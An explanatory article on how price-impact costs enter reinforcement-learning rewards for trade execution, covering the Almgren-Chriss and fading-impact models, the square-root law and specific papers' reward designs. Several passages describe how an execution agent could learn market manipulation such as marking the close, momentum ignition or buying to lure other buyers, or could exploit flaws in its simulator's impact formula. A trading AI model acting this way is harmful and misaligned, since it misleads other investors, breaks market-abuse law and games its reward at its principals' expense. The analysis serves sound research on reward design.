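# Price-impact cost terms in reinforcement-learning trade execution, and the manipulation they leave unpriced

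## Executing a large order, and training an agent to do it

Trade execution is carrying out a decision to buy or sell a security. When a pension fund decides to sell a million shares, for example, a broker or the broker's program decides how many to sell now, how many to leave for the afternoon and what price to accept. Large orders are hard to execute because of price impact, the change in price that a trader's own trading causes. A big sale pushes the price down while the seller still holds most of the shares. Since around 2000, financial mathematicians have built models of optimal execution that estimate this cost and find the cheapest schedule. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have also trained programs to execute trades by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score.

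Designers of such programs often take the cost formulas from the older models and subtract them from the score. These impact cost terms suit a trader who wants to execute an order cheaply. But a trader whose own trades can move the price can also make money in other ways, and a formula that measures the cost of an order correctly can still leave those ways profitable.

### One order to sell a million shares

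Most trading on stock exchanges runs through an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. An invented stock might have this at the top of its book at ten in the morning, with further bids from $49.96 down:

| Buyers bid | Shares | Sellers ask | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49.99 | 4,000 | $50.01 | 5,000 |
| $49.98 | 6,000 | $50.02 | 7,000 |
| $49.97 | 10,000 | $50.03 | 9,000 |

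The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread, here two cents. The point halfway between them, $50.00, is the mid-price, and traders treat it as the current price of the stock. At that price, the fund's million shares are worth $50 million.

Nobody in this market will pay $50 million for the million shares this minute. Selling 20,000 shares uses up all three bids in the table and brings in an average of $49.977 a share. That is a fiftieth of the order, and selling the whole million at once would reach bids far below the price at which the fund decided to sell. So the broker splits the order into slices and sells them over hours, as new buyers arrive.

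Splitting also helps to hide the order. According to AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets supervisor, large orders leave a footprint of steady pressure and predictable timing, and an algorithm that learns to recognise it can trade ahead of the rest of the order. But waiting is risky, since the price may fall for reasons unrelated to the fund while it still holds most of its shares. Brokers use standard schedules as a compromise. A time-weighted schedule sells equal amounts in equal intervals, and a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) schedule sells more in the hours when the market trades more.

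The result is usually measured by implementation shortfall, the difference between the order's value at the price when the fund decided to sell and what the fund received. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026) computes it per share as the average price of all the trades minus the mid-price at the start, with the sign reversed for a sale so that a positive number is always a cost.

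Suppose the broker sells the million shares in slices of about 20,000, completing a quarter of the order in each quarter of the day. The average prices for the four quarters are $49.95, $49.89, $49.82 and $49.76. The overall average is $49.855, so the fund receives $49,855,000. Its implementation shortfall is $145,000, or 14.5 cents a share, which traders would quote as 29 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

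The shortfall combines the effects of different causes. If bad news had lowered the stock's price by ten cents at noon, the shortfall would have been larger through no fault of the broker. If the whole market had risen that day, the shortfall could have been negative, meaning a gain.

### Two effects of one sale

Selling the first slice of 20,000 shares had two effects. The first was temporary impact, the worse price a trade gets because of its speed or size, which ends once the trade is done. The slice sold for $49.977 a share when the mid-price was $50.00, so this impact cost the fund 2.3 cents a share, or $460 in all. The fund would have paid less if the broker had sold the same shares in smaller pieces, with time for new bids to arrive in between.

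The sale also moves the market price. With the three best bids gone, the highest remaining bid is $49.96 and the mid-price drops to $49.985. Buyers come back over the next few minutes, the best bid recovers to $49.98, and the mid-price settles at $49.995. Of the 1.5-cent fall in the mid-price, the one cent that recovered is transient impact, a shift in the market price that fades. The remaining half-cent is permanent impact, perhaps because buyers have concluded that someone has a reason to sell.

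The half-cent shift is smaller than the 2.3 cents, but it lowers the price of the 980,000 shares still to be sold, which costs $4,900, more than ten times the $460. Fifty such slices take the mid-price from $50.00 to $49.75. How much of the shift lasts is an empirical question, and models make different assumptions about it. De Witt and Pakkanen, citing studies that find gradual decay, assume that all of it fades.

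### The same order as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning treats the order as a chain of decisions, one per minute in the version that de Witt and Pakkanen use. At each step the agent, the program being trained, receives a state, which is a set of numbers such as the shares left to sell, the time left, the spread, and recent volume and volatility. It then chooses an action, here the number of shares to sell in the next minute, and receives a reward, which is a single number. If the designer scores each step in dollars against the starting mid-price, the reward for the first slice is −460. An episode is one order from first step to last. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes it to increase the total reward over an episode. In the example the total is −145,000, which is the implementation shortfall with a minus sign.

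De Witt and Pakkanen train their agent with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that uses two neural networks. The actor represents the policy and gives a probability to each possible action, while the critic predicts the future reward from a given state.

Suppose 700,000 shares remain and the critic predicts −128,000 for the rest of the order. The actor usually sells about 20,000 shares in such a state, but this time it samples a sale of 30,000, and the rest of the order ends up costing $122,000. That is $6,000 better than predicted, so the training algorithm makes a large sale in similar states slightly more probable. One good outcome may be luck, but luck averages out over many episodes. The algorithm also limits how much any single update can change the policy, which matters where a bad update could cost money.

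An agent needs far more training episodes than anyone would pay for in a live market, so it trains in a simulator. De Witt and Pakkanen built theirs from minute-by-minute records of about 400 US stocks. Recorded prices cannot react to an agent's sales, so the simulator worsens the price of each trade by the impact that a formula predicts from the agent's recent trading. On 4,900 test orders worth $21 billion in total, one of their agents fell 2.13 basis points short of the starting mid-price, against 5.23 for a VWAP schedule. On a $50 million order, that difference is worth about $15,500.

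The saving was measured in a simulator, however, so it is only as reliable as the impact formula. On held-out data, the formula had an R² above 0.02, meaning it explained somewhat more than 2% of the variation in returns. Public evidence from real trading is also scarce. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed research up to the end of August 2026 and found few audited records of AI trading with live capital.

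Some live execution uses reinforcement learning. The Canadian bank RBC offers clients a trading platform, Aiden, which its *Artificial intelligence* page describes as using deep reinforcement learning to adapt to the market in real time. AFM came across no such technique when it studied trading firms' algorithms in 2023, but by April 2026 it was reporting that AI, including self-learning models, played a growing role in the algorithms that split large orders, though it gave no count.

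On any platform, the agent learns only from what the reward includes. Two policies might both end the day with a shortfall of $100,000. One does so by waiting for moments when many buyers are in the book. The other places buy orders it never lets anyone fill, so that other traders think demand is rising and bid more. The training algorithm receives the same number from both, so training does not favor the first.

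Leaving something out of the reward can hide a harm, but it can also remove an incentive to manipulate the price. If the fund holds options on the same stock and the designer leaves them out of the reward, their value doesn't affect training, so the agent gains no reward by moving the stock price to raise their value.

### Trading that the law forbids

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), defines market manipulation to include any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an artificial level. Traders have a defence if they can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the supervisor accepts.

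The article then lists specific cases of manipulation, two of which bear directly on execution agents. One is buying or selling at the opening or close of the market with the actual or likely effect of misleading investors who act on the displayed prices, including closing prices. The other is placing orders, by algorithm or any other means, that create or are likely to create a misleading signal, in particular orders "to initiate or exacerbate a trend". Both provisions are unchanged in the December 2024 consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024).

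Both practices have familiar names, and the official descriptions are in Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016), which fills in the detail of the main regulation:

- Marking the close is deliberate buying or selling at the reference time of a trading session, such as the opening, the close or the settlement, in an effort to raise, lower or hold the reference price at a specific level.
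- Momentum ignition is entering orders or making trades that are likely to start or strengthen a trend, and to encourage others to speed it up or extend it, in order to open or close a position at a favourable price.

The fund with a million shares to sell could do either. Buying in quick bursts at ten o'clock to set off a rise, then selling to the traders who joined in, would be momentum ignition. If the fund held an option that paid out below $49.80, selling hard in the last minutes to keep the closing price under that level would be marking the close. But heavy selling near the close is often ordinary, because many buyers trade then; AFM notes that a rising share of equity volume trades at the close. The Commission's indicators include trades near a reference time whose size clearly moves the price, but only as an illustration of the practice.

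In the EU, Article 12 depends largely on effects, actual or likely, while the Commission's descriptions of the two practices also refer to purpose, with words such as "deliberately" for marking the close. An agent that has learned to sell into the close because doing so raised its reward fits Article 12 more easily than the Commission's description. Intent is central in the United States, where Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers trades that raise or depress a security's price when the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell it. AFM holds that firms remain fully accountable for how their self-learning models behave.

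Mathematical papers on price impact use "price manipulation" in another sense, to mean a series of trades that returns the trader to their starting holding and has a positive expected profit due only to their own impact. "Profitable round trip" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "manipulation" for the legal sense. A trader can have a profitable round trip without misleading anyone as the law defines it, and can mark the close without making a round trip.

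### When the price move pays

When a fund sells a million shares, every fall in the price hurts it, so an impact cost term that charges the agent for those falls works well. Now suppose the fund also holds a contract on three million shares of the same stock that gains a dollar per share for every dollar the closing price falls. The order costs $145,000 to execute and has lowered the mid-price by 25 cents by the time it is finished. If the close reflects that drop, the contract gains $750,000. Even if the impact cost term charges exactly the right $145,000, the fund is still $605,000 ahead. If the designer counts the contract in the reward, the agent will learn to sell in whatever way lowers the close the most relative to the cost of selling.

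An agent that may buy as well as sell could profit from moving the price without an outside contract. It could buy first, let the price rise and sell at the higher price. Whether this is profitable depends on how much of the rise remains when it sells and on how other traders respond. AFM describes how a self-learning algorithm that needs to sell might discover that placing buy orders attracts other buyers and improves its selling price. AFM presents this as a possibility and cites no observed case.

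Firms use controls such as price collars and maximum order sizes, which sit outside the AI models and check orders before they reach the market, according to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body that drew on discussions with its members. These controls cap how far an agent can push a price, but a push within the limits still makes money if it earns more from the order itself, other holdings and the traders who follow than the impact cost term charges for it.

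## What the temporary and permanent cost terms charge for

Impact cost terms usually start from the model that Almgren and Chriss (1999) built in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* for a trader who has to sell a block of shares by a deadline. The model splits price impact into a temporary and a permanent part and calculates the cost of each. When permanent impact is proportional to the number of shares sold, its cost is the same however the trader schedules the sales. An agent trained on these costs learns how fast to trade, but the permanent term gives it no incentive to move the price less.

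### From the price equation to the expected cost

A trader holds X shares and has to sell them all in a number of periods, each τ days long. In period k the trader sells nₖ shares and has xₖ left afterwards. Almgren and Chriss write the market price after period k as

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + σ√τ ξₖ − γnₖ

The middle term is random price movement, where σ is the stock's daily volatility in dollars and ξₖ is a random draw that averages zero. The last term is permanent impact: each share sold lowers the market price by γ dollars, and the price does not recover while the order lasts. The time taken to sell the shares does not appear in this term because permanent impact is linear in trading speed here. Almgren and Chriss also allow nonlinear functions of trading speed, for which speed does not cancel out.

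The price that the trader receives for the shares sold in period k is

Pₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − ε − ηnₖ/τ

Here ε is the fixed cost of selling a share, roughly half the spread plus fees. The ratio nₖ/τ is the trading speed in shares per day, and multiplying it by η gives the temporary impact in dollars per share. Temporary impact lowers Pₖ but does not affect the next market price because, in the model, buyers return before the next period begins.

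The expected shortfall is the starting value XS₀ minus the expected proceeds. The random terms average out, which leaves three costs:

- The fixed cost is ε on every share, or εX in all.
- The temporary cost is ηnₖ/τ on each of the nₖ shares in a slice. Over the whole order it comes to (η/τ)Σnₖ², where Σnₖ² is the sum of the squared slice sizes.
- The permanent cost arises because each slice sells at a price that the earlier slices have pushed down. For every pair of slices, the trader loses γ times the size of the earlier one times the size of the later one.

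The sum over pairs has a simple form. Since X is the total of all the slices, X² equals the sum of their squares plus twice the sum of their products in pairs. The permanent cost is therefore ½γX² − ½γΣnₖ². Adding the three costs gives the expected cost of the order:

E = ½γX² + εX + ((η − ½γτ)/τ) Σnₖ²

Waiting also adds risk, because the variance of the cost, V = σ²τΣxₖ², grows with the number of shares left unsold and how long they stay unsold. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises E + λV, where λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk.

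### A permanent cost that no schedule can lower

The term ½γX² depends only on the impact coefficient γ and the order size X. As the shares are sold, the market price falls linearly from S₀ to S₀ − γX. The first share loses nothing to permanent impact, the last loses γX, and the average share loses half of that, so the whole order loses ½γX². Trading faster makes the price fall sooner but does not change how much it falls per share sold.

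*Robust Strategies for Optimal Order Execution in the Almgren-Chriss Framework* (2012) gives the same model in continuous time, where the permanent price shift at any moment is γ times the number of shares sold so far. Every policy that sells the full order of X shares pays the same permanent-impact cost, ½γX², so a designer training an agent on this version could double γ or set it to zero without changing the best schedule.

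Only the temporary cost and the risk term can differ between policies. The temporary cost penalises fast trading, and the risk term penalises delay because it grows with the number of unsold shares. Neither term includes how far the agent has moved the price.

This result depends on a fixed order size and a constant γ. An agent that can choose how much to trade has a reason to trade less, because ½γX² quadruples when the order doubles. If γ halved after the first day, a trader who waited until then would pay half the permanent cost and move the price half as far.

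Macrì and Lillo (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying*, trained agents in simulated markets with constant impact coefficients and in others where the coefficients drifted at random. For a risk-neutral trader facing constant coefficients, the cheapest schedule is equal slices, and their agent learned a schedule very close to this at a similar cost. This was an easy test, because the random sales the agent tried early in training already averaged equal slices. With drifting coefficients, where no exact solution is known, the agent did better than the benchmark schedules.

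Designers also have a theoretical reason to keep permanent impact linear. *On regularized optimal execution problems and their singular limits* (2021) reports that Huberman and Stanzl proved that, under suitable assumptions, permanent impact must be linear in a market without profitable round trips.

### One million shares in five days

Almgren and Chriss illustrate the model with a million shares of a $50 stock, sold in five daily slices. The stock trades five million shares a day, has a spread of 12.5 cents and moves by about 95 cents on a typical day. They set the impact coefficients by rules of thumb, not by estimating them from trades. For temporary impact, they assume that trading 1% of the daily volume costs one spread, which makes η 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. For permanent impact, they assume that selling 10% of the daily volume lowers the price by one spread, which makes γ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

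The pension fund in the earlier example faced the same γ, since each sale of 20,000 shares lowered the market price by half a cent. Permanent cost therefore made up about $125,000 of the fund's $145,000 shortfall.

The table applies the cost formula to three schedules for the order. The risk-averse schedule is optimal for λ = 10⁻⁶, the value Almgren and Chriss use. It sells about 458,000 shares on the first day, then 252,000, 142,000, 86,000 and 62,000 on the next four days. The expected total for every schedule includes the same $62,500 for the spread.

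| Schedule | Permanent cost | Temporary cost | Expected total | Standard deviation | Price shift after day 1 | Price shift after day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal slices | $125,000 | $475,000 | $662,500 | $1,041,000 | 5.0 cents | 25 cents |
| Risk-averse | $125,000 | $724,000 | $911,000 | $603,000 | 11.5 cents | 25 cents |
| One block on day 1 | $125,000 | $2,375,000 | $2,562,500 | $0 | 25 cents | 25 cents |

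The block costs almost four times as much as the equal slices, and the whole difference comes from temporary impact. Spreading the order over ten days instead of five would halve the temporary cost to $237,500, but the price would still end up 25 cents lower.

The schedules differ in when the price falls. After one day, the risk-averse schedule has pushed it down more than twice as far as the equal slices have, though both schedules incur the same total permanent cost. An agent with any reason to lower the price at the end of the first day could do so by selling early, and the only extra cost would be the temporary charge on trading speed.

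None of the three schedules includes a purchase. Almgren and Chriss show that, in this model, the best way to sell never involves buying unless the price drifts predictably or its successive moves are correlated. That result assumes the trader wants only to keep the order's cost and risk low.

### Why the temporary coefficient needs a deduction

The cost formula multiplies Σnₖ² by η − ½γτ, slightly less than η. The ½γτ is subtracted because of how the model divides time into steps. The shares sold in period k trade at a price based on Sₖ₋₁, the market price before their sale shifts it, so their permanent impact lowers the price only of later slices.

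The single block has a temporary cost of $2,500,000 and no permanent cost, because no slices come after it. Five equal slices have a permanent cost of $100,000 and a temporary cost of $500,000. Almgren and Chriss count the full $125,000 as permanent cost for both schedules, then subtract the excess ($25,000 for the slices and $125,000 for the block) from the temporary cost. The totals are the same either way. The deduction shrinks as the periods get shorter and disappears in continuous time.

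The coefficient left after the deduction must stay positive, because otherwise the cost falls as the selling becomes more concentrated. In the example it is 2.375 × 10⁻⁶, and it would reach zero if each period lasted 20 trading days. With 30-day periods, selling the million shares at once would cost about $83,000 before the spread, while selling them in two halves one period apart would cost about $104,000. Selling everything at once would be cheaper in the model because a single block is not charged for its own permanent impact. If the agent can also buy, some round trips become profitable.

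Orders aren't executed in monthly steps, but a simulator can also break the condition by leaving out temporary impact. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, note that many simulators charge a flat fee of 10 basis points per trade, whatever its size. If a designer added permanent but not temporary impact to such a simulator, η would be zero, the condition would fail for any step length, and the cheapest policy would be to sell everything in the first step. To avoid this, a designer can check that the temporary impact of each share sold in a step exceeds half of its permanent impact.

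### Impact that fades

Permanent impact that lasts for the whole order is a strong assumption, and Anna Obizhaeva and Jiang Wang replaced it with a description of the order book. In their model, as *High-Resilience Limits of Block-Shaped Order Books* (2014) describes it, the book holds the same number of shares at every price beyond the best quotes. A sale uses up bids and pushes the price down in proportion to its size, and then the book refills at a finite speed. Impact decays exponentially at a constant rate ρ, so the shift at time t is

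D(t) = κ Σ nⱼ e^(−ρ(t − tⱼ))

where the sum runs over the sales made so far, nⱼ is the size of a sale, tⱼ is its time and κ is the price shift per share. A slice of n shares costs n(D + ½κn), where D is the shift left over from earlier slices. The half appears because the slice works its way evenly through the book, so its average share loses half of the slice's own shift. Unlike the Almgren and Chriss arithmetic, this formula charges each slice for its own impact, so it needs no deduction.

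Suppose κ equals the γ of the earlier example, and leave out the spread. Selling the million shares in one block then costs $125,000 at any rate of decay. The cost of five equal daily slices depends on how fast the shift fades:

| Fading of the price shift | Cost of five equal slices | Price shift just after the last slice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $125,000 | 25.0 cents |
| Half in five days | $101,500 | 19.3 cents |
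| Half in one day | $55,600 | 9.7 cents |
| All of it overnight | $25,000 | 5.0 cents |

Under linear permanent impact, shown in the first row, trading the order in slices costs exactly as much as trading it as one block. In every other row, the cost of moving the price depends on the schedule, and spreading the order out also leaves the price closer to where it started. The claim that an agent has no reason to move the price less is therefore true only when the impact is permanent.

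The second row uses a rate found in current training environments. Abbade and Costa's "permanent" impact decays with a default half-life of five days, so it is transient in the terms used here. They also implemented the Obizhaeva and Wang model but have not yet evaluated it systematically.

Charging an agent for fading impact still does not train it to keep the final price as close as possible to the starting price. *Optimal execution strategies in limit order books with general shape functions* (Alfonsi and Fruth, 2007) gives an explicit formula for a risk-neutral trader's cheapest schedule. In the example with a one-day half-life, this schedule sells about 286,000 shares on the first day, 143,000 on each of the next three days and 286,000 on the last. It costs $53,600, about $2,000 less than selling in equal slices, but it leaves the price down 10.7 cents, compared with 9.7 cents for equal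 slices.

The last slice is large because the agent has no shares left to sell at the lower price that slice causes. The cost term charges for a price shift only while the agent still has shares to sell, so others bear the cost of any shift that remains after the final sale.

### The square-root law

Both models make the price shift proportional to the number of shares sold, at least for a single trade. Measurements of large orders show a different pattern, the square-root law:

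I = Yσ√(Q/V)

I is the average price change from the start of an order to its end, Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily volume, σ is its daily volatility and Y is a number of order one. An order ten times as large moves the price only about 3.2 times as far.

The largest test is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. These gave 2,299 data sets for individual stocks. Sato and Kanazawa estimated the power of Q instead of assuming it was one half. It averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a bias in their estimator, and Y averaged 0.842. The data do not record traders' intentions, so they inferred the large orders from runs of trades in the same direction by the same desk.

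For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports that a square root fits clearly better than a straight line or a logarithm. Its estimate of Y is 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Studies that agree on the shape can therefore differ by a factor of two in the size of the charge.

With the Tokyo average for Y, the impact I on the stock in the Almgren and Chriss example is a fall of about 8 cents for an order of 50,000 shares and 25 cents for an order of 500,000. Their permanent term gives 1.25 and 12.5 cents. The levels are not directly comparable, because I includes temporary impact and the permanent term does not. But the permanent term is linear, so it grows tenfold between the two orders, while I only about triples. A γ fitted to large orders will therefore understate the impact of small ones.

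The square-root law also matters for scheduling, because it does not depend on how long the order takes to execute. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of equal size, one executed at 0.1% of market volume and one at 1%. Under the law, both have essentially the same impact. If impact were linear in each trade and faded at a fixed rate chosen to reproduce the square root, it would be proportional to Q/√T, where T is the order's duration, and the slower order would move the price about 3.2 times less. Bouchaud and colleagues say that such a difference would be impossible to miss and that the data do not show it.

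If they are right, slower trading does not reduce the price impact, at least for orders up to about a tenth of daily volume, where most of the evidence lies. The price shift also grows with the square root of the number of shares sold so far, so the average share sells for less by two thirds of the final shift at any speed. An order of 500,000 shares in the example would cost about $84,000 in impact whether it took an hour or a day. An agent trained on a fading-impact formula would still learn to spread out its sales, but some of the savings it made in the simulator would not appear in the market.

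Impact fades once an order is over. Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2015), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, cite studies in which the price returns partly or completely to its earlier level. They explain both this fading and the square-root law with a latent order book, meaning the orders traders would place if the price came closer, most of which are not visible. In their model, impact follows a square root at any trading speed, but its size is independent of speed only when trading is fast. Bouchaud and Mastromatteo, who both worked on that model, now write with Tóth that this fast regime does not seem to match the orders for which the law is observed.

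Their 2026 paper examines Bonart's explanation, which derives the law from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. They find it implausible that the market could work out which anonymous trades belong to the same trader, as his argument requires, and lean towards a mechanical cause. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports that view with Tokyo data, in which artificial orders assembled by randomly shuffling traders' identities had the same impact as real ones.

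*Beyond the square root* (2014), however, presents evidence that impact depends logarithmically on both an order's size and its share of market volume. If so, trading the same order more slowly would move the price less, and a charge on speed would also discourage some displacement.

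## How impact costs are written into reinforcement-learning rewards

An optimal-execution model gives the expected cost of a whole schedule, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs a score after every trade. Designers include the impact cost in that score in different ways. Some worsen the price at which the simulator fills each trade, so impact reduces revenue. Others subtract a separate penalty based on the trade's size, the distance from a planned schedule or the part of the order book the trade uses up. If the agent manages a whole portfolio, the designer can deduct the impact cost from the portfolio's value and use the change in that value as the score.

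### Impact inside the execution price

The simplest version charges for speed. Zheng, He and Yang (2023), in *Optimal Execution Using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a trader selling cryptocurrency and write the price received as

Ŝ = S − kν

where S is the market price, ν is the selling speed and k is the amount by which one unit of speed lowers the price. This is the temporary impact of the Almgren and Chriss model, so its cost again grows with the square of the speed. The formula has no permanent impact. The objective also includes a penalty that grows with the square of the unsold quantity, which gives the agent a reason to finish on time.

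The simulator that de Witt and Pakkanen built in early 2026 uses transient impact instead. Each sale worsens the price by an amount proportional to the square root of its share of market volume, and the effect fades exponentially. They fitted the formula separately for each stock and dropped about a third of the stocks, for which it explained too little of the variation in returns. Their reward is

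r = −(C₁ + C₂ + Δ + 0.1ζ)

C₁ is the average shortfall per share so far against the mid-price at the start of the order, and C₂ is the same shortfall against the market's volume-weighted average price. Δ penalizes the agent for departing from a target trading rate, and ζ penalizes it for unsold shares. Price impact enters the reward only through C₁ and C₂, which use the prices worsened by that impact.

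C₁ overweights early trades because it is an average over all the trades so far, and the simulator subtracts it again every minute. Suppose an order has two equal slices whose prices fall c₁ and c₂ short of the starting price. The agent loses c₁ after the first slice and ½(c₁ + c₂) after the second, for a total of 1.5c₁ + 0.5c₂. The first slice's shortfall counts three times as much as the second's, although a cent of shortfall on either costs the client the same.

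Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), in *TT-DAC-PS*, put both the temporary and the permanent impact of the Almgren and Chriss model into the simulated price. Their reward, however, is the relative fall in the modelled cost and risk of the shares still to be sold:

r = (U(qₜ₋₁) − U(qₜ)) / U(qₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the number of shares left after step t, and U(q) is the expected cost of selling them plus λ times the variance. The formula does not include the price the agent has just received. Because the reward is a ratio, doubling both the expected cost and the risk term would leave it unchanged. Zaznov and colleagues chose the ratio so that one reward scale would fit different stocks, but it also removes the overall level of impact from the training signal. A hard limit partly makes up for this by capping sales at 1% of the order per step, except at the last step, when the simulator sells whatever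 remains. Zaznov and colleagues report that, in tests on ten US stocks, the agent had a lower average implementation shortfall than time-weighted, volume-weighted and Almgren–Chriss schedules.

### Penalties added to the reward

A designer who fills trades at recorded prices can subtract the impact cost as a separate item. Zakaria, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution*, use

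r = (p/p̄ − 1)a − αa²

where a is the fraction of the order sold in a given minute, p is the price at which it sells and p̄ is the stock's average price that day. The first term rewards the agent for selling above the day's average. The second makes large trades expensive: selling the whole order in one minute costs α, while spreading it evenly over the 390 minutes of a US trading day costs α/390. They say that their reward was influenced by 2021 work in which Fang and others added a penalty to control risk when training agents on Chinese stocks.

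Since a is a fraction of the order, the same α gives a thousand-share order and a million-share order the same cost as a proportion of their value. In the Almgren and Chriss model, that proportion grows with the order. In the earlier example of a million shares at $50, sold in daily slices, the temporary cost corresponds to an α of 0.05. For two million shares, α would be 0.1. An agent trained with an α suited to the smaller order would sell the larger one too fast.

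The penalty does not have to depend on impact at all. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, score each step as a weighted sum of revenue and a regularizer, which is a term that steers the agent towards a preferred kind of solution:

r = n·P − β(q − q*)²

The first term is the cash from selling n shares at an average price P. In the second term, q is the number of shares left and q* is the number that would be left if the shares were sold in equal slices. The paper prints a plus sign before β, but it describes the term as holding the agent to an even schedule, so deviating from that schedule must reduce the reward.

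Selling in equal slices is the cheapest schedule for a risk-neutral trader with constant impact coefficients, so a penalty for deviating from that schedule can stand in for an impact charge. The substitute fails when the agent is off schedule. An agent that is 40,000 shares behind is penalized every minute until it catches up, even in minutes when it sells nothing. It can end the penalty by selling all 40,000 shares at once, which moves the price most.

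Zhang and colleagues tested three values of the regularizer's weight, β, on orders to sell 0.5% of the previous day's volume in 30 minutes, using order-book records for 100 heavily traded Chinese stocks. Compared with no regularizer, a β of 0.1 lowered the average trading cost by about 1.7 basis points, and a β of 1 raised it by about 1.9. The revenue term mattered more. Agents scored on cash received had costs about 5.3 basis points lower than agents scored on the change in unrealised profit, the gain on shares not yet sold. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unrealised-profit design to a 2018 paper by Ning, Lin and Jaimungal.

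A penalty can also depend on what a trade does to the order book. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, train an agent to buy 20,000 shares within 30 minutes, choosing each second to buy nothing or up to 80 shares. The reward is

r = n(P₀ − P) − αd − βR

where n is the number of shares bought, P₀ is the price when the order arrived, P is the price paid and d is the depth of the book that the purchase consumed. The last term applies only at the end, when R is the number of shares still to buy. They set α to 2 and charge 5 for each missing share.

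The paper does not give the unit of d. If d counted shares, the total penalty would be the same for every completed order and would not affect the schedule. The reported averages differ between strategies, so d probably measures how far into the order book a purchase reaches.

The incentive to finish comes mainly from the penalty for missing shares. Hafsi and Vittori expected the depth penalty to encourage early completion too, since it makes most trades score below zero while a finished order scores zero. But before the deadline, a second in which the agent buys nothing also scores zero. The trained agent finished after 63% of the window on average. Its depth penalties added up to more than those of equal slices, but its purchase prices were closer to the arrival price.

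### Scoring a whole portfolio

An agent that manages a portfolio has no order to complete. It decides every day what to buy and sell, and its reward depends on the portfolio's return after costs. For each dollar it trades, the March 2026 environments by Abbade and Costa charge

ε + (β + ½α)σx/V

where ε is half the spread, x/V is the trade as a share of average daily volume, σ is daily volatility, and β and α set the size of temporary and permanent impact. By default ε is 5 basis points. The rate per dollar rises with the size of the trade, so the total impact charge rises with its square.

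The three environments turn the resulting return into different rewards. The portfolio-optimisation environment, in which the agent chooses the weight of each stock, uses the logarithm of the return. The margin-trading environment, which allows borrowing and bets on falling prices, combines profit with a rolling Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. The main stock-trading environment scores how much each day changes the Sharpe ratio:

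z − ½Hz²

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the day's return differs from its running average, and H is the running Sharpe ratio. Another penalty applies when the portfolio falls further below its previous peak.

In all three, impact cost reaches the agent as a slightly lower return, combined with everything else that changes the portfolio's value. A cost of two basis points of the portfolio is small next to a daily movement of about 1%, so the agent needs many days of data to tell them apart. The reward also depends on the market value of the remaining holdings, which is a problem if the agent's own trades have raised that value.

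### Where the simulated price comes from

The simulator affects what an agent can learn about its own impact as much as the reward does. A replay simulator plays back recorded prices in order, and the agent's trades cannot change them. Zhang and colleagues replay snapshots of the order book taken every three seconds, and the agent's orders execute three seconds after it decides. A large market order uses up several levels of the recorded book, so the agent experiences temporary impact, but the next snapshot is the same whatever the agent did. As Hafsi and Vittori point out, the price has to return to its historical path, so replay can reproduce only temporary impact.

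Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this. Permanent impact that is linear in the number of shares would not change the best schedule, and studies of real markets find that order books refill quickly. The first reason holds for an agent that only has an order to complete, but not for one that would benefit from a different price. In replay, the price never moves in response to the agent's trades, so the agent cannot learn to push the price, but it also never experiences the later cost of having pushed it.

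Replay also makes it easy for an agent to memorise past prices. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on simulated price histories in a simplified task with no price impact. With 1,000 samples, it scored 4.03 in training and 1.41 on new prices. With 100,000 samples, it scored 1.86 and 1.83. The overfitted agent had learned to sell most of its shares at the peaks of particular histories. In a market, selling that many shares at once would lower the peak price.

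Replayed market data does not respond to an agent's trades, so some simulators use a formula to model the response. Macrì and Lillo generate the whole price path from a formula, while de Witt and Pakkanen, Zaznov and colleagues, and Abbade and Costa add a modelled shift to recorded data. In either case, an agent can learn how much selling now worsens its later prices under the formula.

Hafsi and Vittori object that once a designer has specified the price process and the impact, the traditional mathematical solution is already optimal and training adds nothing. That is true only where such a solution exists, and there was none for Macrì and Lillo's drifting impact coefficients. A more serious limit is that the agent also learns any mistakes in the impact formula. If the formula makes it profitable to buy first and sell later, an agent free to do both can discover this in training. Abbade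 and Costa's agents can buy and sell, whereas those of de Witt and Pakkanen and of Zaznov and colleagues cannot trade against their order.

In a responsive simulator, other simulated traders react to the agent. Hafsi and Vittori use ABIDES, which simulates an exchange with many automated traders. Their standard market has 1,000 traders who trade at random, 102 who trade on an estimate of the stock's underlying value, 12 who follow recent trends, and market makers who update their prices every second. Impact arises from trading in this market rather than from a formula. A large purchase uses up sell orders, the market makers move their quotes, and the trend followers may start buying too, so the purchase can have both short-lived and lasting effects.

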